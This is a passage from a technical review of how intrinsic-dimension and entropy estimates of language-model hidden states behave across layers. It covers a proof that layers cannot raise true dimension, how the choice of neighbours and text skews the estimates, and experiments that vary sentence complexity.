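Experiments by Sun and colleagues also separate the attention sinks from the massive activations. They trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and changed how the layers normalise their vectors. One change reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 92. Perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal, was 10.0 instead of 10.1, so the model predicted text about as well. The share of attention sinks fell only from 46 to 42 per cent. Models can therefore limit mixing through sinks without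 massive activations of the usual size, even though removing the massive activation from the trained Llama 3 8B removed the sinks too. The sinks may well have a function, but these results give little reason to think that the low entropy has one of its own.

In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) question whether the low-entropy layers represent meaning well. They used sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a sentence that shares many words with the original but means something else. A layer succeeds if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the third sentence. With averaged vectors, success often dipped in the middle layers of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 before recovering. Scores on MTEB classification, retrieval and similarity tasks dipped similarly at about 40 to 60 per cent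 of the depth, but clustering and reranking scores did not.

Probes for token identity also did worst around the middle layers, so these layers had lost surface information without a matching gain in meaning. The best MTEB scores usually came from the last few layers, though not always the final one. This conflicts with the middle-layer advantage in the two earlier studies, and differences between the models may explain part of the conflict. Rizwan and colleagues report a similar dip in a model with attention in both directions, whose entropy stayed roughly constant across layers. The dip therefore doesn't depend on the entropy valley, and neither did the middle-layer advantage in BERT and Mamba.

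Other researchers treat the valley as something to avoid. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) looks for informative layers in two models whose entropy falls and then rises again across the layers. It selects high-entropy layers from the second half of the network. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) describes the near-zero entropy in the middle of an ordinary transformer as a collapse, and presents a design that has narrower middle layers and avoids this collapse.

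Some evidence from MTEB suggests that middle layers hold abstract information. But low within-prompt entropy is poor evidence for this, because one nearly constant vector can make the entropy low whatever the other tokens represent.

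## Do the estimators measure a dimension at all?

Every ID profile described so far rises somewhere in the network, but Schulte and Rügamer argue that the true ID of the representations cannot rise. If they are right, the estimators rank the layers wrongly, in addition to their known tendency to underestimate high dimensions.

### Why a layer cannot raise the dimension

The true ID in this argument is the pointwise dimension, which describes how fast the share of the data inside a ball shrinks as the ball's radius approaches zero. It is a fair standard for these estimators. Schulte and Rügamer show that maximum likelihood and TwoNN converge to the pointwise dimension as the sample grows without limit and the neighbourhoods shrink to zero size, if the data have a continuous density on a manifold. They state that GRIDE also estimates the pointwise dimension.

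The proof needs one property of the layers. A function f is Lipschitz if there is a fixed number L such that two outputs are never more than L times as far apart as their inputs:

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖.

Multiplying by 5 is Lipschitz with L = 5, but taking the square root isn't, because its slope grows without limit near zero.

Suppose a Lipschitz layer sends the point x to y. Every point within a distance ρ of x lands within Lρ of y. The ball of radius r = Lρ around y therefore holds at least as large a share of the data after the layer as the ball of radius ρ around x held before it. Write μ for the distribution before the layer and ν for the distribution after it. Taking logarithms and dividing by log r, which is negative for small radii and so reverses the inequality, gives

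log ν(B(y, r)) / log r ≤ log μ(B(x, ρ)) / (log ρ + log L).

As ρ approaches zero, log ρ falls without limit while log L stays the same, so the effect of L vanishes. In this limit, the left side is the dimension after the layer and the right side is the dimension before it. A layer can therefore bend, fold or flatten a sheet, but it can't raise the sheet's dimension from two to three.

However, the effect of L fades very slowly as ρ shrinks. For one-dimensional data, the share inside a ball is roughly ρ, so for a layer with L = 1,000 the right side is 2 when ρ is 10⁻⁶, 1.33 when ρ is 10⁻¹², and 1.05 when ρ is 10⁻⁶⁰. The theorem is exact in the limit but allows large changes at any radius that a sample could reach.

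Applied layer by layer, the result shows that the true ID cannot rise with depth. Schulte and Rügamer prove the same for the Hausdorff dimension, another standard definition. The result also holds if the data lie on several separate manifolds, because the proof works on each of them. To check whether mixing classes caused the rise in the estimates, they estimated the ID of single image classes in ResNet-34, a convolutional network, and those estimates rose too.

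A constant bias can't explain the conflict. If an estimator always returned half the true ID, true values of 40, 40 and 30 in three layers would give estimates of 20, 20 and 15. The theorem doesn't allow the true ID to rise from one layer to the next, so the estimates couldn't rise either. The same holds for any estimator whose result depends only on the true ID and increases with it. The bias must therefore change from layer to layer, and Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the profile isn't even a relative guide to the true ID.

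### Does the premise hold for attention?

Continuity alone would not be enough for the proof. Hilbert's space-filling curve maps a line segment continuously onto a square, raising the dimension from 1 to 2. It stretches short distances by a factor that grows without limit as the distances shrink. For example, points a millionth apart on the segment can end up about a thousandth apart in the square.

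Most parts of a transformer are Lipschitz, including the linear maps, the usual activation functions and the residual additions. A chain of Lipschitz functions is also Lipschitz. Standard self-attention, however, is not Lipschitz if its inputs can be arbitrarily large, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*. In their simplest example, each token is a single number. A token with the value 0 attends equally to all the tokens, and its output changes with its input at a rate that grows with the variance of the tokens' values. If the constant in their formula is set to 1, the rate is 1 for the tokens 0, 1 and −1, but about 6,667 for the tokens 0, 100 and −100.

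Kim and colleagues also point out that attention is Lipschitz when its inputs stay within fixed bounds. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) explains that the inputs do stay bounded in practice, because transformers normalise the vectors that enter attention, which keeps them inside a ball whose size depends only on the model's weights. Even a massive activation a thousand times as long as the other vectors has an ordinary length after this step. For inputs in such a ball, Castin and colleagues prove that L grows no faster than the square root of the number of tokens, up to a constant factor, and they prove similar bounds for the masked attention in causal models. On real text in BERT and GPT-2, they measured slower growth, at about the fourth root. A later review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), also describes attention as locally but not globally Lipschitz.

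The proof needs only a local property, because it only concerns balls that shrink to a point. Schulte and Rügamer list some operations that fall outside the theorem, such as routing each token to the few parts of a network with the highest scores, which can make the output jump. But the premise holds for the ordinary transformers in the published profiles.

The choice of points causes a more serious problem, which Schulte and Rügamer do not discuss. In a transformer, attention makes the last token's state after a layer depend on the previous states of all the earlier tokens as well as its own. The theorem therefore applies to the states of the whole sequence taken together, and the last token's state can gain dimensions from the others.

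In vision transformers, for example, Schulte and Rügamer represent each image by an extra token that starts with the same vector for every image. Before the first layer, this token's cloud is therefore a single point with dimension 0. Once attention mixes in information from the image, the points differ and the dimension can rise. This doesn't violate the theorem, because the full set of token vectors contained that variation from the start. The same reasoning applies to the last token of a text and to the average over tokens, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out a rise in the dimension of language models' across-prompt clouds. The theorem applies most directly to convolutional networks, where researchers usually take the complete output of a layer.

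### Finitely many texts, finitely many points

Schulte and Rügamer's second result closes this gap for language models, because it applies to any choice of token and needs no Lipschitz condition. A vocabulary is finite, so there are only finitely many texts of any given length. A deterministic model turns each text into one hidden state per position and layer. The set of possible hidden states at a layer is therefore finite if text length is limited and countable if it isn't, and in both cases its dimension is zero.

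Under the pointwise definition, the dimension is zero at the hidden state of any text with positive probability. Suppose one text makes up a millionth of the distribution. Any ball around its hidden state, however small, then contains at least a millionth of the distribution. The dimension is the limit, as the ball shrinks, of the logarithm of the share inside divided by the logarithm of the radius. This ratio is at most 1 at a radius of 10⁻⁶ and at most 0.1 at a radius of 10⁻⁶⁰, and it approaches zero.

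Under the strict definition, the true ID of a language model's representations is therefore zero at every layer. This also makes the first theorem trivial for text, since both sides of its inequality are zero.

The result is correct but has limited practical importance. With a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens, and a sample of 10,000 can't reveal that the full set is discrete. By the same reasoning, a sheet of paper has dimension zero if we treat its atoms as points, and so does any collection of digital photographs, because a file stores each pixel with finite precision. Schulte and Rügamer reply to the last example that light varies continuously and only the recording is discrete, whereas words are discrete to begin with. That difference is real, but it doesn't affect the estimates, because a nearest-neighbour method uses only the distances in the sample.

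### Why the estimates rise

If the estimates don't follow the true ID, something else must make them rise and fall so consistently. To find it, Schulte and Rügamer took the last-token states of 10,000 Wikipedia prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, and measured the neighbour distances that the estimators use at every layer, out to the 64th neighbour. The distances grew with depth in all three models. In the early layers, near and far neighbours moved away by similar amounts, which brought the ratios of their distances closer to 1 and raised the estimate. Later, the far neighbours moved away slightly faster, and the estimate fell a little.

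If a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 10 and 11, the TwoNN formula gives an estimate of 1/ln(11/10), or about 10.5. Adding 10 to both distances gives 20 and 21, which raises the estimate to 20.5. Doubling the original distances gives 20 and 22, which doesn't change the estimate because the ratio is the same.

Schulte and Rügamer then considered what might push the points apart. The number of coordinates is the same at every layer, so it can't be the cause. The average cosine similarity between prompts hardly changed with depth, staying around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and around 0.8 in Pythia. The length of the vectors did grow, in a curve much like that of the neighbour distances. They conclude that this growth very likely drives the distances and so produces the ID profile. They suggest that the model moves the last tokens of different prompts into different regions of the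 space as it adds the context needed to predict the next word.

Growth in length can't be the whole explanation. If every vector became twice as long, every distance would double and no ratio would change, as in the third pair of distances above. And in Schulte and Rügamer's own measurements on convolutional networks, the estimated ID rose in the early layers even though vector lengths tended to shrink with depth.

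The effect on the estimate depends on how the growth is distributed. If a layer adds variation in many new directions, unrelated to the variation already present, every squared distance grows by roughly the same amount. For example, if two distances are 10 and 11, adding 300 to their squares increases the distances to 20 and 20.52, and the estimate rises from 10.5 to about 39. Doubling the length of every vector would also double the distances, but the estimate would stay at 10.5.

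This calculation is an illustration and not a finding about real models. A cloud that spreads out in many directions produces neighbour distances with ratios close to 1, so saying that the ratios approach 1 is another way of saying that the estimated ID is high. It doesn't show that the estimate is an artefact.

### The match with entropy

Schulte and Rügamer also compared the ID profile with the von Neumann entropy of the same last-token clouds. In Llama, Mistral and Pythia, the entropy rose strongly in the early layers and fell later, much like the estimated ID. The two curves were also similar in convolutional networks and vision transformers. This entropy is computed across prompts, so the result doesn't conflict with the compression valley, which concerns the tokens within one prompt.

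A layer can raise the entropy by stretching the narrow directions of a cloud, which makes the variance more even. Schulte and Rügamer therefore suggest reading the ID profile as a sign of how variance is distributed over linear directions, rather than as the dimension of a manifold.

The evidence for the match is a plot of the two quantities on separate vertical axes. No correlation is reported, so the comparison concerns only the shape of the curves. Two smooth curves that each have one broad hump will look alike even if they have different causes. A stronger test would change the text as well as the layer, for example by shuffling the words, which nearly removes the ID peak, and check whether the two quantities still move together.

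The two measures can also differ in principle. The closed curve with 20 coordinates described earlier has an ID of 1, but its variance is spread evenly over 20 directions. If entropy and estimated ID agree closely in language models, the clouds may bend little over the distances that matter, so that local and global counts of directions give similar results. The high-dimensional peak would then reflect linear spread, which researchers could measure without a nearest-neighbour estimator.

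### Dimension at a finite scale

People who use these estimators can reply that they never meant the dimension in the limit of zero radius, and part of this reply is already in print. Denti and colleagues, who developed GRIDE, tested it on two-dimensional data with a little noise in a third direction. They call 2 the true value, although GRIDE returned about 2.85 at the scale of the noise. The strict definition gives 3, because the noise fills the third direction however small the ball. So from the start, they treated dimension as a property of the data at a chosen scale and regarded the answer at very small scales as wrong.

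Later users of GRIDE take the same view when they look for a plateau before choosing k. Osman and colleagues, who cite Schulte and Rügamer, ran GRIDE on eight models at six scales, with the farther neighbour ranging from the 16th to the 512th. In their main model, the peak in the middle layers was relatively stable across scales, and they regard it as a real property of how the network organises its representations. They conclude that the estimates are meaningful geometric quantities but can measure different things at different scales. However, they don't address the proof.

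The rest of the reply is reasoning and not published work. A dimension at a finite scale can be defined by comparing two balls around the same point, with radii r₁ and r₂:

d(r₁, r₂) = log[ μ(B(x, r₂)) / μ(B(x, r₁)) ] / log(r₂ / r₁).

This is the pointwise definition without the limit.

Points spread evenly over a flat strip of length 1 and width 0.001 have a true dimension of 2. Around a point near the middle, a ball of radius 0.05 holds about a tenth of the strip and a ball of radius 0.1 holds about a fifth. Doubling the radius doubles the share, so d is 1 at that scale. Doubling the radius quadruples the share, which makes d equal to 2, only at radii below the strip's width. In a sample of 100 points, neighbours are typically about 0.01 apart, ten times the width, so TwoNN returns about 1.

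If a layer then stretches the width a thousandfold, the strip becomes a square, and the same 100 points give an estimate close to 2. The layer is Lipschitz with L = 1,000, and the true dimension stays at 2, as the theorem requires. The entropy of the cloud also rises, from almost 0 to 0.69, the value for two equal directions. The new estimate correctly reflects a change in the data, because variation that was too small to affect the distances between neighbours is now large enough to affect them.

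Without contradicting the theorem, a layer can therefore raise the estimate by enlarging faint variation until it affects the neighbour distances, or lower the estimate by shrinking variation until it no longer affects them. This resembles what a language model has to do with context. The difference between two openings of a sentence may have almost no effect on the last token's state at first and a large effect a few layers later.

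If we accept this reply, an estimate no longer means much without a stated scale. Studies usually fix the number of neighbours k across layers, not the radius. With 10,000 points and k = 32, GRIDE compares the ball that holds about 0.3 per cent of the points with the one that holds about 0.6 per cent. The profile therefore shows each layer's dimension at whatever radius contains those shares. This quantity is well defined and doesn't change if the whole cloud is stretched, but it depends on how many texts the researchers sampled. With 100,000 points on the original strip, many neighbours would be much closer together than the strip's width, and the estimate would be nearer to 2 even before any layer had transformed the strip.

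### Token embeddings and the manifold hypothesis

Schulte and Rügamer assume a manifold for the sake of argument and ask whether its dimension can rise. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, question whether the manifold exists. They studied the embedding tables of GPT-2, Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B.

Their test counts the other tokens within a given distance of a token and plots that count against the distance, both on logarithmic scales. On a manifold, the slope at short distances should be constant and equal to the dimension. A significant change of slope is evidence against a manifold around that token. The researchers also tested for a looser structure called a fibre bundle, which resembles the thick wire from the first section. At short distances, points spread through the wire's thickness as well as along its length, so the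 slope is high. At longer distances, only the length matters, so the slope is lower. A fibre bundle therefore allows the slope to fall with distance but not to rise.

The test rejected the manifold hypothesis at 68 of about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2, 33 of about 32,000 in Llemma, 40 of about 32,000 in Mistral and 54 of about 50,000 in Pythia. It rejected the fibre bundle hypothesis at a few tokens in the first three models and at none in Pythia. Many of the irregular tokens were word fragments or could appear only at the start of a word. Robinson and colleagues suggest that words with several meanings may cause some of the irregularities.

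Robinson and colleagues used a significance level of 0.001, and only about one token in a thousand failed the test. Without a correction for the number of tokens, chance alone would produce about 50 rejections in GPT-2 and 32 in Mistral. They say their reported p-values account for multiple testing, and the smallest ones for the manifold test, between 5 × 10⁻⁹ and 3 × 10⁻⁷, are far too low to be due to chance. The evidence against a manifold at some tokens is therefore good, but the number of such tokens is less certain.

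The variation between tokens is more striking. In GPT-2, the middle half of the dimensions estimated at short distances ran from 20 to 531, with a median of 389. At longer distances, the median was 14. A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, and a single ID for the embedding table would hide most of the variation between tokens. The fall from 389 to 14 also shows how much the estimate depends on the scale.

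The test can't distinguish a sharp corner from a very tight bend, so a manifold that curves strongly over short distances would also fail. Robinson and colleagues estimated the distance within which the test is valid by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens. They also treated the tokens as a sample from a continuous set. Strictly, a finite table of separate points is a manifold of dimension zero, so their result, like the ID estimates, depends on the scale at which the points are examined.

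Most ID profiles describe hidden states, which already contain context, rather than the embedding table. Robinson and colleagues argue that the irregularities can persist in a model's output. They prove this for almost all possible transformers, under conditions on the number of output tokens and the dimension of the token set. By their figures, Mistral and Pythia meet these conditions even with the higher dimensions measured at short distances. The proof doesn't show that any particular trained model is typical or how irregular the states are in a given layer.

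Mabrok's theory starts at the first layer for this reason, and he cites his own ID estimates as confirmation that the hidden states from there onwards lie on a smooth manifold. This is weak support, because a nearest-neighbour estimator returns a number for any set of distinct points, whether or not they lie on a manifold. The zero-dimension result doesn't refute him, because he only requires a manifold that contains all the hidden states, and a smooth manifold can contain a countable set of points. But manifolds of many different dimensions can contain the same points, so the points alone don't determine the true dimension.

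### What the proof refutes

The proof and the zero-dimension result together refute the literal reading of an ID profile, in which the hidden states at each layer lie on a manifold, the estimator approximates its dimension, and a peak means that the manifold has gained dimensions. This way of speaking is still common. In August 2026, for example, Vallisa and colleagues wrote that token representations are supported on a manifold of lower dimension, which their estimator measures, but for text the only dimension that follows from the strict definition is zero.

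Schulte and Rügamer don't question the earlier measurements. They found a rise in their own models, and they take its consistency across separately trained networks as a sign of an important geometric phenomenon. The proof also gives no reason to expect the differences that Cheng and colleagues found between ordinary and shuffled text. The estimates change with training and word order, even if they don't measure a dimension.

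Schulte and Rügamer propose that better estimators should, at a minimum, never give results that rise across the layers of a Lipschitz network. To meet this requirement on the strip, an estimator would have to return 2 for 100 points that are almost perfectly in line. The same points could come from a slightly wavy curve with a dimension of 1, and no method can tell from the sample which shape produced them. An estimator that always returned the same number would also pass, but it would miss the change in spread that makes the profile worth measuring.

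## How much does the choice of text and scale change the result?

An estimated ID depends on which texts supply the points and on the scale, which is set by the number of neighbours, k, that the estimator uses. The choice of text can reverse a finding. Osman and colleagues compared 10,000 texts ending in nouns with 10,000 ending in prepositions, and the noun set had the higher ID in nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B. When they matched the two sets for the number of different final words and how often each word occurred, keeping the model, estimator and k the same, the preposition set had the higher ID.

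### Eleven datasets with different numbers of final words

To find the cause, Osman and colleagues took four-sentence passages from Wikipedia and cut each one at a randomly chosen word in the fourth sentence. They used about 84 million of these passages to build eleven datasets, each with 10,000 passages ending in nouns. The first dataset has a single noun in 10,000 different contexts. The others have 25, 50, 100, 250, 500, 1,000, 1,250, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 different nouns, with the passages divided equally among them. They drew four versions of each dataset, with the same nouns but different passages, and the estimates hardly varied between versions.

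They then ran GRIDE on the final token's hidden state at every layer, with k set to 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512. GRIDE compares two neighbours, and they use k for the rank of the farther one, so the nearer one has rank k/2. Cheng and colleagues label the scale by the nearer neighbour in their study of five models, so their k = 32 is the same setting as k = 64 here.

At every scale, the curves for Qwen3-8B formed two groups. Datasets with few nouns had a low ID in all layers, and datasets with many nouns had a high one. Within the low group, the ID was higher for datasets with fewer nouns, while within the high group it was higher for datasets with more nouns, until it levelled off. One dataset at each scale belonged to neither group. Its curve started near the low ones and joined the high ones by the last layers.

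### Local and global regimes

Hidden states of the same word in different contexts are usually closer to each other than to those of other words, so each noun forms a small cluster. If both of the neighbours that GRIDE compares end in the same noun as the point, the estimate describes how that noun's representation varies with context. Osman and colleagues call this the local regime. In the global regime, both neighbours end in other nouns, and the estimate describes how different nouns are arranged.

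The switch between the regimes follows from counting. Let N be the number of passages and n the number of different nouns, so that each noun has m = N/n passages. A point then has m − 1 other points with the same noun. If k is smaller than m, both neighbours can share the noun. Once k reaches m, the farther neighbour must have a different noun, and once k/2 reaches m, the nearer one must too. The switch therefore begins at k = m, which means

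n = N/k.

With 10,000 passages and k = 64, this is about 156 different nouns. The dataset with 100 nouns has 100 passages per noun, so it is in the local regime. The dataset with 500 nouns has 20 per noun, fewer than k/2 = 32, so it is in the global regime. The dataset with 250 nouns has 40 per noun and falls in between. The same calculation places exactly one of the eleven datasets in between at every scale, which matches the single stray curve that Osman and colleagues found.

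| k | Switch begins at N/k nouns | Dataset in between | Passages per noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 625 | 1,000 nouns | 10 |
| 32 | 313 | 500 nouns | 20 |
| 64 | 156 | 250 nouns | 40 |
| 128 | 78 | 100 nouns | 100 |
| 256 | 39 | 50 nouns | 200 |
| 512 | 20 | 25 nouns | 400 |

If this account is right, only the ratio k/m should matter. Osman and colleagues plotted the estimates against k/m for four layers, and the curves for all six scales fell onto one line without fitted parameters. The match was a little looser in the last layer. The switch also came at the predicted point in the other seven models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, DeepSeek LLM 7B and four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters). Another dataset, which mixed nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and names, gave the same result.

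Counting proves that a point's neighbours must include other nouns once the passages with its own noun run out, but not that the passages with its own noun are the nearest. Osman and colleagues checked this by measuring what share of a point's m − 1 nearest neighbours had the same noun. The share was close to 1 in the early and middle layers, but fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 in the last layers for the datasets with the most nouns. That is still far above chance, but the local regime is less clearly defined near the output.

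For the in-between dataset, the estimate may not describe the dimension of anything. GRIDE's estimate is roughly ln 2 divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the distances to two neighbours. If the neighbours are at distances 10 and 10.7, the estimate is about 10. If the farther one lies across a gap between two clusters, at distance 15, the estimate falls to 1.7. This may be why the in-between dataset starts near the low curves.

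The reason for the order of the curves within each group is less certain. Osman and colleagues suggest that the ID is higher with fewer nouns because each noun then has a larger cluster, which shows more of the ways context can change its representation. The edges of the clusters could also produce this order. With 100 nouns and k = 64, a point's neighbourhood includes almost two thirds of its cluster and reaches the edge, which lowers the estimate. With a single noun, the neighbourhood includes less than 1 per cent of the cluster.

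### Nouns, prepositions and the two peaks

The formula explains the reversal between nouns and prepositions. The unmatched sets had more than 2,600 different nouns but only about 43 prepositions. Each noun had about 4 passages, far fewer than k = 128, and each preposition had about 233. The nouns were therefore in the global regime, while most of the preposition passages were probably in the local one, so the comparison was between the arrangement of thousands of nouns and the variation within single prepositions. The matched sets had 25 words each, with 400 passages per word, which puts both in the local regime.

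The matched result therefore shows that the representation of a typical preposition varies in more directions across contexts than that of a typical noun. This is plausible for words like "of", which mean little without context. The result doesn't show that prepositions as a class have a higher dimension than nouns as a class. Osman and colleagues note that Domenichelli and colleagues (2026) found higher-dimensional representations for open classes of words, such as nouns, than for closed ones, such as prepositions. Domenichelli and colleagues noticed that the classes also differed in diversity, but did not control for it.

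The peak in the middle layers is stable across scales and appears in both regimes, which strengthens the case that it isn't a sampling effect. In the local regime, a point's neighbours share its final word, so the peak there must come from differences in the preceding context. This evidence is limited because Osman and colleagues judged the peak's stability from the shape of the curves and used only passages from English Wikipedia.

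A second, sharper peak appeared in the late layers, but only in the in-between dataset, which has 250 nouns. Osman and colleagues regard it as an artefact. The clusters loosen in these layers, so more of a point's neighbours come from texts that end in a different word, and the estimate moves from one regime to the other. A researcher who used only this dataset and k = 64 could easily mistake the peak for a late stage of processing.

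Late second peaks in ordinary text may have the same cause. This would help explain why one study found a second peak in Llama and Mistral and another didn't, but nobody has tested it. The explanation doesn't directly apply to the second peak in Image GPT, because Valeriani and colleagues averaged over all the positions in an image instead of using the final token.

### Ordinary text mixes the regimes

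In ordinary text, some final words are more common than others. "The" makes up about one word in twenty in English, so about 500 of 10,000 texts cut at an arbitrary word would end in it. With k = 64, those texts are in the local regime, while any text whose final word appears at the end of fewer than 32 of the 10,000 is in the global regime. The ID profile of a general corpus therefore averages over both regimes, in proportions that depend on the word frequencies, k and the number of texts.

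This affects the comparison between ordinary and shuffled text. Shuffling a whole corpus keeps the word frequencies, so the mixture of final words stays about the same. A change in that mixture therefore can't explain the loss of the peak. But Cheng and colleagues sometimes used a different k for the two kinds of text, which changes the balance between the regimes, so a comparison at the same k would be cleaner.

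The formula also links sample size and scale. With k fixed at 64, increasing the sample from 10,000 texts to 100,000 moves the switch from 156 different words to about 1,560. For TwoNN, which uses only the two nearest neighbours, the switch comes at 5,000 different words in a sample of 10,000. TwoNN and GRIDE can therefore describe different things in the same hidden states.

The same counting applies whenever points cluster. Osman and colleagues suggest that texts from a technical field might form tighter clusters than general texts. Doimo and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, with an average of about 160 per subject. These questions cluster by subject in the early layers, so an estimator with a small k would mostly measure variation within a subject there.

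### How far the estimators agree

Osman and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen3-8B with the maximum-likelihood estimator and found the switch at the same points. They conclude that the switch is a property of the representations, not of GRIDE. But the counting argument applies to any method that uses neighbours up to the k-th, so we should expect the two estimators to agree.

In *Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models*, Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni (2023) tested twelve estimators on three OPT models, with datasets ranging from film reviews to computer code. Nine of the estimators were based on neighbours, and three of these gave no sensible results. One returned a dimension of 10 for almost every layer and dataset, and the other two returned nearly the full number of coordinates.

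The remaining neighbour-based estimators correlated with each other. Their results often disagreed with those from principal component analysis and from Fisher separability, which estimates the dimension from how easily flat boundaries separate single points from the rest. With the neighbour-based estimators, datasets with a larger vocabulary generally had a higher ID. For one of these estimators, the rank correlation between vocabulary size and ID was 0.50 in OPT 6.7B. With the other two methods, a larger vocabulary generally went with a lower ID. Fisher separability is known to give values that are too low when the points are unevenly distributed.

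Estimators agree less on within-prompt clouds. Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, compared four estimators on the tokens of single texts, using three small models. All the pairwise correlations were above 0.45, but at 0.45 one estimate accounts for only about a fifth of the variance in the other. TwoNN differed most from the rest. Persistent homology dimension, which is based on how points join into connected groups as the distance threshold grows, agreed best with the others, with correlations above 0.67 on the same model's hidden states. Pedashenko and colleagues had first removed about a third of the texts because they were too short or had unstable or extreme estimates, so agreement on unfiltered text could be worse.

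Neighbour-based estimators tend to rank datasets similarly, so the choice among them is probably not the main source of error. But they share the assumption of constant density and a bias in high dimensions, so several of them can give similar results that are all wrong or that all reflect the same quirk of the sample.

Two conflicts between studies by overlapping teams illustrate the effect of text and scale. Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni found mostly flat ID profiles in OPT 6.7B, but their later study with Doimo, Laio and others found a clear peak in the same model. In the first study, scrambling the word order of Wikipedia text raised the maximum ID according to nearly all the neighbour-based estimators, including TwoNN, but in the later study it lowered the ID.

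The final words may explain part of the second conflict. The first study split texts only where they exceeded the model's maximum length, so many of them presumably ended in a full stop. Scrambling each text would change the final token of most of them and so move the cloud towards the global regime, where the ID is higher. The later study cut every text at the twentieth word, so scrambling hardly changed the mix of final words. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the ID rose even more when the first study replaced every token with a fixed substitute, and texts that shared a final token would still share one after that change.

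### Length, sample size and averaging

*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* reports that the maximum ID largely increases with text length. It was highest for 100-word passages from Wikipedia, lower for constructed 18-word sentences, and lowest for constructed sentences of 8 to 13 words. The ID was also higher for sentences with four clauses than for sentences with two clauses built from the same template.

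However, the longer sentences could also vary in more ways, because the template allows different nouns or verbs in eight places in a four-clause sentence and only four in a two-clause sentence. The 18-word sentences also ended in one of only 65 verbs, or about 154 sentences per final word in a set of 10,000. TwoNN, the estimator in this study, would be in the local regime for those sentences, while many of the Wikipedia passages ended in rarer words. The contrasts between two versions of a sentence are safer in this respect, because both versions end in the same word in the sets where the template fixes the sentence structure.

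The falling profile of the ambiguous and unambiguous sentences may also be due to their final words. The researchers suggest that the mix of nouns, adverbs and adjectives in that position may have shaped the whole profile.

For natural text, length seems to matter less. Cheng and colleagues obtained nearly the same profiles with 128 words as with 20, and Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni found no significant correlation between a dataset's average text length and its maximum ID. Length matters more directly for within-prompt clouds, because a short text is a small sample. Pedashenko and colleagues excluded texts of fewer than 150 tokens because the estimates varied too much. Viswanathan and colleagues used a higher threshold of about 500 tokens.

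Small samples usually give estimates that are too low. Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni estimated the ID of the last layer of OPT 6.7B using samples of about 200 to 50,000 texts from a corpus of books. Most of the estimates rose with sample size and began to level off at around 10,000 texts. The set of ambiguous sentences had only 2,176 items in each sample, which may be why its ID was no higher than that of slightly shorter sentences in samples of 10,000.

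More data doesn't remove the dependence on scale. *Less is More* (2025) reports separate TwoNN estimates for the neighbourhood of each token, in samples of 60,000 tokens pooled from many texts. The averages stabilised as the number of texts grew, but the estimates still depended on the size of the neighbourhood. Valeriani and colleagues discarded three quarters of their points before running TwoNN, because the estimate changed least with sample size when they kept between a half and an eighth of the data.

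Averaging over tokens avoids dependence on a single final word, but it lowers the estimate. Valeriani and colleagues think the large drop at the start of their image network probably occurred because the first block had only 16 channels, which gave the averaged vectors 16 coordinates, compared with 128 to 512 in later blocks. They expect averaging to preserve the shape of the profile in transformers, which have hundreds or thousands of coordinates at every layer. But in text, averaged vectors could still cluster by topic or vocabulary.

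### Checks for any claim about intrinsic dimension

A reader should be able to find the following in any study that bases a conclusion on estimated ID:

- whether each point is a text or a token, and whether a text's vector comes from its last token or from an average
- the number of different final words and the number of texts for each, compared with the farthest neighbour that the estimator uses
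- estimates at several values of k, showing whether a peak stays in the same layers
- estimates from smaller samples of the same data, showing whether the result has levelled off
- for comparisons between kinds of text, evidence that the sets match in length, sample size and final words
- for shuffled or otherwise altered text, the same k as for the original
- a result from a method that doesn't rely on neighbour distances, or a reason for leaving it out

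## Does the dimension reflect how complex a text is?

Several studies use controlled text to test whether a higher ID means a more complex text. Researchers can match two sets of sentences for length, vocabulary and final word, and change only how the words fit together. If the estimated ID still differs, the mix of final words isn't the cause. A text can be complex because it has more structure, such as clauses inside clauses, or because the model predicts it less well. A sample of texts can also be complex because it contains more combinations of words. These properties usually rise together, so the most informative results come from texts where one changes and another stays the same.

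### Sentence pairs that differ in structure

Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built three sets of English sentence pairs for *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena*. They ran the pairs through the six models in which they had replicated the middle-layer ID peak, and again applied TwoNN to the last token's hidden state.

In a coordinated sentence, "and" links four clauses of equal rank. The matching subordinated sentence replaces each "and" with "that", so each clause sits inside the one before it. In a right-branching sentence, the relative clause comes at the end. In a centre-embedded sentence, it separates the subject from its verb, which makes the sentence harder for people to process. In the last set, the relative clause could describe either of two people in some sentences and only one in others. The table gives the result for each set, and "the peak" means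 the model's ID peak on ordinary Wikipedia text.

| Simpler sentence | More complex sentence | Where the complex version has the higher ID |
|---|---|---|
| The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting … (two more clauses) | The blacksmith is babbling that the politicians are doubting … (two more clauses) | From the peak, or just before it, onwards; much earlier in Qwen |
| The politicians advised the potters that were waiting | The potters that the politicians advised were waiting | In the layers before the peak; slightly longer in Pythia |
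| The boy of the mother who gave birth got cold | The friend of the mother who gave birth got cold | In most layers, by a small margin |

The effect of subordination grew with the depth of nesting. It was absent or very small with two clauses, and weaker with three than with four. Sentences joined by "or" also had a higher ID than those joined by "and" in five of the six models, even though neither kind is nested. Baroni and colleagues suggest that "or" adds meaning by introducing alternatives.

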